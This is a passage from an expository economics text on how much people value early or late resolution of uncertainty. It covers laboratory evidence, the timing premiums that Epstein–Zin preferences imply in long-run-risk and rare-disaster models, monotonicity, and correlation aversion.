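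Hidden plans can't explain why anyone would strictly prefer to see her own box last. The peak-trough model can explain all four main types that Gul and colleagues identify, including people who always want early news and people who always want to wait. But the model allows two weights and a curve to be chosen separately for each person, and each person made only four choices.

None of these counts tests conditional independence directly. A student who satisfied reduction but violated conditional independence would be indifferent in all four problems, just like an expected utility maximiser. To tell the two apart, the experimenters would have had to give the same students other choices as well, for example between A and B and between C′ and D′, with a real wait between the draws.

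### Short waits and small prizes

People waited two minutes in the box experiment and half an hour in Zarate-Pina's. A person may feel little dread or hope in that time. Zarate-Pina suggests that the short wait could explain why so few subjects strictly preferred early or late resolution. An experiment by Florian Zimmermann, which Gul and colleagues describe, had a longer wait, and people still disagreed. They chose when to roll three dice that would decide whether they won. 45% wanted to roll all three on the first day, 31% wanted to roll one a day, and 24% wanted to roll all three on the third day.

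Small prizes make percentages misleading. A student with a one-in-three chance of winning $10 has expected winnings of $3.33. If she refuses 50 cents to hear the result a minute or two earlier or later, she gives up 15% of that amount. Meissner and Pfeiffer's subjects gave up an average of 4.5% for a difference of five weeks. The student may think 50 cents is too little to bother with, and her preference about timing is probably not three times as strong as theirs. Applying either percentage to a lifetime's consumption requires an assumption about how the premium grows with the stakes and the wait.

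Larger prizes did not restore reduction in Halevy's experiment, but even $20 is a modest sum. Outside the laboratory, the stakes are higher and the news usually has some practical use. Zarate-Pina cites a study that offered free genetic testing to men and women with a family history of breast and ovarian cancer. Only 43% asked for their results, although the results could have helped them decide about surgery. The results' usefulness for planning can't explain why the others declined, but it could explain some of the requests, so the study doesn't show how many people would have wanted the news for its own sake.

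## How large a timing preference do applied models imply?

An economist who sets risk aversion and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution in Epstein–Zin preferences also fixes a preference over when uncertainty resolves. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) lists uses of these preferences in asset pricing, business cycles, monetary and fiscal policy, optimal taxation, climate policy and pension plans. The implied preference for early news does little harm if it is small, but if it is large, the results may depend on an attitude that the economist never meant to include.

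The best-known case is the long-run-risk model, which Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron published in 2004. In this model, expected consumption growth drifts slowly up and down. According to *Consumption and Investment in Incomplete Markets with Epstein-Zin Preferences in Infinite Horizon* (2026), these persistent movements help explain why shares earn so much more than safe assets, why safe interest rates are low, and why share prices are volatile.

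### Paying to learn everything next month

Epstein and colleagues imagine a person who normally learns each month's consumption when the month arrives. Someone offers to tell her next month about all her future consumption. She can't use the information to change her plans, and in return she must give up a fixed fraction of her consumption at every date, including today. The largest fraction she would accept is her timing premium,

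π = 1 − U/U*,

where U is the value of learning gradually and U* the value of learning everything next month. (Chew and Epstein's timing premium, by contrast, measures a change in odds.)

In the Bansal–Yaron calibration, monthly shocks to consumption have a standard deviation of 0.78%. Shocks to expected growth are 0.044 times as large, but 97.9% of each one carries over to the next month. The monthly weight on the future, β, is 0.998. The table gives some of the premiums that Epstein and colleagues calculate, including two for models in which consumption occasionally collapses.

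| Consumption process | Risk aversion | Elasticity | Timing premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent growth each month | 10 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Independent growth each month | 10 | 1 | 7.8% |
| Independent growth each month | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5% |
| Persistent growth | 10 | 1 | 27% |
| Persistent growth | 10 | 1.5 | 29% |
| Persistent growth and volatility | 10 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Rare disasters, constant probability | 4 | 2 | 18% |
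| Rare disasters, persistent probability | 3 | 1 | 42% |

With a risk aversion of 7.5, the three premiums for persistent growth are still 20%, 23% and 24%. In the last model, Jessica Wachter's, the premium falls from 42% to 22% if the probability of disaster is held constant.

### Where the size comes from

With an elasticity of one, we can work out the premium by hand. We first assume that growth is independent from month to month, so each shock permanently raises or lowers consumption but reveals nothing about later shocks. If the logarithm of next month's value is normally distributed, a person with a risk aversion of 10 deducts 4.5 times the logarithm's variance from its average. We call this deduction her risk charge and write σ² for the variance of a monthly shock, which is about 0.000061.

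- If she learns gradually, she faces a new shock with variance σ² each month. She discounts each month's charge back to today, so the total is 4.5σ²(β + β² + β³ + …), or about 0.137.
- If she learns everything next month, she discounts the shocks themselves before she assesses the risk. Variance depends on the square of a shock's size, so the discount factor is squared too. The total is 4.5σ²β(1 + β² + β⁴ + …), or about 0.068.

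Early news therefore halves the charge. A charge of 0.137 lowers the value of her consumption by 13%, and a charge of 0.068 lowers it by 7%. She would give up about 7% to move from the first to the second. (The 7.8% in the table is higher mainly because Epstein and colleagues use a slightly larger variance for independent growth.)

With persistent growth, she also faces shocks to expected growth. Each is initially only 0.044 times the size of an ordinary shock, but its effects on consumption accumulate for years. After discounting, they add up to about 44 times the initial shock, so a shock to expected growth matters about 1.9 times as much to her as an ordinary shock (0.044 × 44 ≈ 1.9). Its variance counts 3.7 times as much, and adding this to the ordinary shock's variance makes both charges 4.7 times as large.

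| | Independent growth | Persistent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from risk if she learns gradually | 13% | 47% |
| Loss from risk if she learns everything next month | 7% | 27% |
| Timing premium | 7% | 27% |

The losses are relative to riskless consumption with the same average log growth. Early news halves the loss from risk in both columns. The premium is therefore large under persistent growth because the loss from risk is itself large there.

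Epstein and colleagues attribute between two thirds and three quarters of the total loss from risk to late resolution, but their measure exaggerates its share. They divide the value of the early plan by the value of a riskless plan. If risk lowered a plan's value by 48% for a person who did not care about timing, this ratio would still be 0.52, even though late resolution would account for none of the loss. In the calculation above, late resolution accounts for half of the total loss.

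### Can the models' users defend these numbers?

One defence of a large timing preference is that early news helps people make plans that the model leaves out, as Kreps and Porteus suggested. Epstein and colleagues find this plausible in theory but want to see a specific plan that could make early news worth so much.

Another objection is that nobody can reliably answer such an artificial question. Epstein and colleagues reply that it is easier to answer than a realistic one. If the person could use the news to change her savings, she would also have to consider her attitudes to risk and uneven consumption, and the investments available to her. They admit that the answer is subjective, but economists already use introspection to judge which levels of risk aversion are reasonable.

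The person in these models also represents the whole economy. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to justify unless everyone has the same Epstein–Zin preferences, but they treat her as a real individual anyway. Someone who uses her only to fit prices may not care whether her timing premium is believable, but would then have trouble justifying the use of her welfare to evaluate policy.

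The models' success in fitting the data is a better defence. An economist could make the premium small by setting the elasticity close to the inverse of risk aversion. But that elasticity would be below one, which in the models of Bansal and Yaron and of Wachter makes the safe interest rate too high or too volatile. Robert Barro adds that an elasticity below one wrongly implies that share prices rise relative to dividends when the economy becomes more uncertain. Epstein has always seen the timing preference as a drawback of separating the other two attitudes, and the dispute is over how large a drawback is acceptable.

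However, a good fit to prices can't show that investors care about timing, because other preferences may fit equally well. Kubler and colleagues found a match between Selden and Stux's preferences and Epstein–Zin preferences, and it extends to asset returns if consumption growth is independent over time. This result covers the cases in which the Epstein–Zin premium is below 10%. Kubler and colleagues leave asset pricing with persistent growth, where the premium is much larger, for future work.

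The laboratory premiums of around 5% are much lower than 27%, but they are for five weeks' notice about a few minutes of video, so we can't infer from them how much a person would pay for news about her whole life.

### Choosing a plan that is worse in every state

Epstein–Zin preferences can also lead a person to choose a plan that is worse however events turn out. Preferences that never do this are called monotone. *On Monotone Recursive Preferences* (Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand, 2017) finds that several of the recursive models suggested by Epstein and Zin are not monotone.

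*A Bird in the Hand is Worth Two in the Grave* (Bommier, Harenberg and Le Grand, 2016) gives an example with two dates. A person has an elasticity of 2 and a risk aversion of 1.5, and weights both dates equally. A fair coin, tossed tomorrow, determines tomorrow's consumption. Each value below is the constant amount that, consumed on both dates, she would find as good as the gamble.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
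|---|---|---|
| Consumption today | 4 | 2 |
| Consumption tomorrow after tails | 1 | 2.5 |
| Consumption tomorrow after heads | 7 | 9 |
| Value if tails were certain | 2.25 | 2.24 |
| Value if heads were certain | 5.40 | 4.87 |
| Value before the toss | 2.98 | 3.04 |

Plan 1 is better after either result, but before the toss she prefers plan 2. She assesses tomorrow's risk on its own, and a gamble between 1 and 7 looks very bad to her. Yet she doesn't mind uneven consumption much, so the 4 she consumes today would make up for low consumption tomorrow. If the coin were tossed before she consumed anything today, she would compare the values of whole plans, and plan 1 would be worth 3.32 and plan 2 3.18.

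The same problem can distort saving. Suppose a person's future income will be either low or high, and she would save more if she knew it would be low. With monotone preferences, she saves an amount between what she would save if she knew her income would be low and what she would save if she knew it would be high. With Epstein–Zin preferences, she may save more than she would if she knew her income would be low, even though saving less would be better for her whichever income she gets. Bommier and Le Grand (2019) prove in *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings* that under monotone recursive preferences, greater risk aversion always increases saving when income is uncertain and interest rates are known.

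Few recursive preferences are monotone. The proof in *Supplement to "On Monotone Recursive Preferences"* (2017) begins with a person who consumes c today and then faces one of several future values x₁, x₂, …. If she gets xᵢ, her lifetime value is W(c, xᵢ). If her preferences are monotone, the value of the whole plan can depend only on these lifetime values and their probabilities, not on how each one divides between today and the future. This restriction leads to the translation invariance that Marinacci and colleagues also derive.

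Bommier and Le Grand (2014), in *A Robust Approach to Risk Aversion*, show that only two kinds of Kreps–Porteus preferences are both stationary and monotone. Uzawa preferences are a form of expected utility in which impatience can depend on consumption. Risk-sensitive preferences use the recursion

Vₜ = u(cₜ) − βθ log E[exp(−Vₜ₊₁/θ)],

where a smaller positive θ means greater risk aversion. Only risk-sensitive preferences separate risk aversion from the elasticity. The drawback is that, unless the elasticity is one, a person's choices no longer scale with her wealth, which makes many models harder to solve.

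The violations of monotonicity may matter little in practice. In a model of lifetime saving calibrated to US data, Bommier, Harenberg and Le Grand get similar results from Epstein–Zin and risk-sensitive preferences. Monotonicity also doesn't guarantee a small timing premium. Epstein–Zin preferences are risk-sensitive when the elasticity is one, so the person in the worked calculation would never choose a plan that is worse in every state, yet she would give up 27% of her consumption for early news.

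### Persistent risks bring news

When growth is persistent, a person can also learn something about later months from this month's consumption. If she likes early news, she values this information, but she loses some hedging because good months are less likely to make up for bad ones. Stanca calls her averse to correlation if the lost hedging always matters more to her than the information.

In the earlier two-day example with the square-root rule, seeing both daily coins on the first day raises their value from 65 to 73. A single coin that decides both days gives her the same early knowledge but is worth only 50. Losing the hedge between days lowers the value by 23, far more than the 8 gained from knowing early.

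To measure the strength of the preference for information, Stanca uses φ, the utility function for risks to future value. Let A = −φ″/φ′ be its absolute risk aversion. For a future value x and a current utility y, the measure is

A(x) − βA(βx + y).

The first term is the person's aversion to risk when uncertainty resolves late, and the second is her aversion to risk when it resolves early. She prefers early resolution if the measure is positive.

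For Epstein–Zin preferences, φ has a constant relative risk aversion k, equal to 1 − s/r, and the measure becomes

ky / [x(βx + y)].

Doubling k also doubles the preference for information. Raising risk aversion to make persistent risks less attractive therefore also makes the information they provide more valuable, which partly offsets the effect. Stanca argues that this is why the models may need such high risk aversion to explain the returns on shares.

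Stanca also calculates a persistence premium, the share of consumption a person would give up to remove all persistence from growth. In the Bansal–Yaron calibration with an elasticity of one, it is about 30% for a risk aversion of 7.5 and about 40% for 10. But this premium reflects ordinary risk aversion as well as correlation aversion. In the coin example, each day's odds stay the same, whereas removing persistence from growth also makes consumption decades from now less uncertain, and any risk-averse person would give up some consumption for that. When Stanca adjusts the monthly shocks so that growth has the same long-run variance with and without persistence, the premium stays at about 30%, but the adjustment does not equalise uncertainty about the level of consumption.

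Stanca compares the models with an experiment by Rohde and Yu, whose subjects valued perfectly correlated payments about 0.8% below independent ones. He calculates that Epstein–Zin preferences match this figure with a risk aversion of about 1.2 if the elasticity is 1.5, and about 1 if it is one. The payments were small and only weeks apart, so the comparison with lifetime consumption is loose, but the gap between 1.2 and 10 is large.

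The choice also matters for policy. Stanca looks for the degree of tax progressivity that maximises welfare in a model where children inherit some of their parents' ability. With standard preferences, making ability more persistent raises the optimal degree from 33% to 35%. With Epstein–Zin preferences and a risk aversion of 10, it rises from about 45% to 52%. An economist who chose 10 only to match share prices would therefore recommend much more redistribution.

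### Can a different φ weaken the link?

Stanca proposes a wider family of functions in which

A(x) = 1/(x/k + b).

Epstein–Zin preferences are the case b = 0, where the preference for information grows without limit as k increases. If b is positive, the measure of this preference approaches (1 − β)/b, which is close to zero for a patient person.

The difference can be large over two dates. Suppose each date pays 5 or 10, the elasticity is 1.5 and β is 0.998. Under Epstein–Zin preferences with a risk aversion of 10, perfectly correlated payments are worth 3.4% less than independent ones. The gap is also 3.4% under an exponential φ with an absolute risk aversion of 0.31, a limiting case of Stanca's family. Yet when current utility equals future value, the measure averages about 2.4 over the relevant range for the Epstein–Zin preferences and is about 0.0006 for the exponential ones.

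The wider family helps less when there is no last date. If consumption is steady, the value of the future is the same every month, so βx + y = x. The measure is then (1 − β)A(x), whatever the shape of φ. At β = 0.998, it is 0.2% of absolute risk aversion. This applies to a single month's delay, and the worked calculation shows that such small effects can add up to 27% over a lifetime. A different φ can still help if it lets the model match share prices with lower risk aversion.

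### Is an axiom to blame?

All the Epstein–Zin examples satisfy conditional independence and stage independence, including the one with a premium of zero. The axioms allow large premiums but don't require them, so a premium of 27% is evidence against a particular combination of preferences and consumption process. Similarly, the person who chose plan 2 over plan 1 didn't violate conditional independence, because the two plans differ in today's consumption and the axiom doesn't restrict how she weighs that difference against a risk that resolves tomorrow.

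Dropping stage independence can make the timing premium larger. Epstein and colleagues replace expected utility with disappointment aversion, keeping the recursion, an elasticity of one and independent growth. This makes the monthly risk charge proportional to the standard deviation of the shock instead of its variance. Good and bad shocks largely cancel out if a person learns about them all at once, but if she learns about them gradually, every bad month disappoints her. If the two rules are matched on the monthly charge, early news removes about 97% of the total charge under disappointment aversion, compared with half under Epstein–Zin preferences, so the premium roughly doubles. If they are instead matched on the risk to lifetime growth, the premium rises much more, from 0.9% to 23% for a risk aversion of 2.

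Models that give up conditional independence, such as those of Selden and Stux and of Zhang, can avoid the premium, but they lead to inconsistent plans or sudden jumps in value. Economists who want to keep conditional independence can try other recursions. Stanca writes that Andreasen and Jørgensen resolve some puzzles in the long-run-risk model by generalising u, the utility function for consumption, instead of φ.

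The consumption process may deserve as much scrutiny as the preferences, because persistent growth roughly quadruples the premium in the worked calculation. Yet Epstein and colleagues note that independent growth fits US data well and that the two processes are hard to tell apart statistically.
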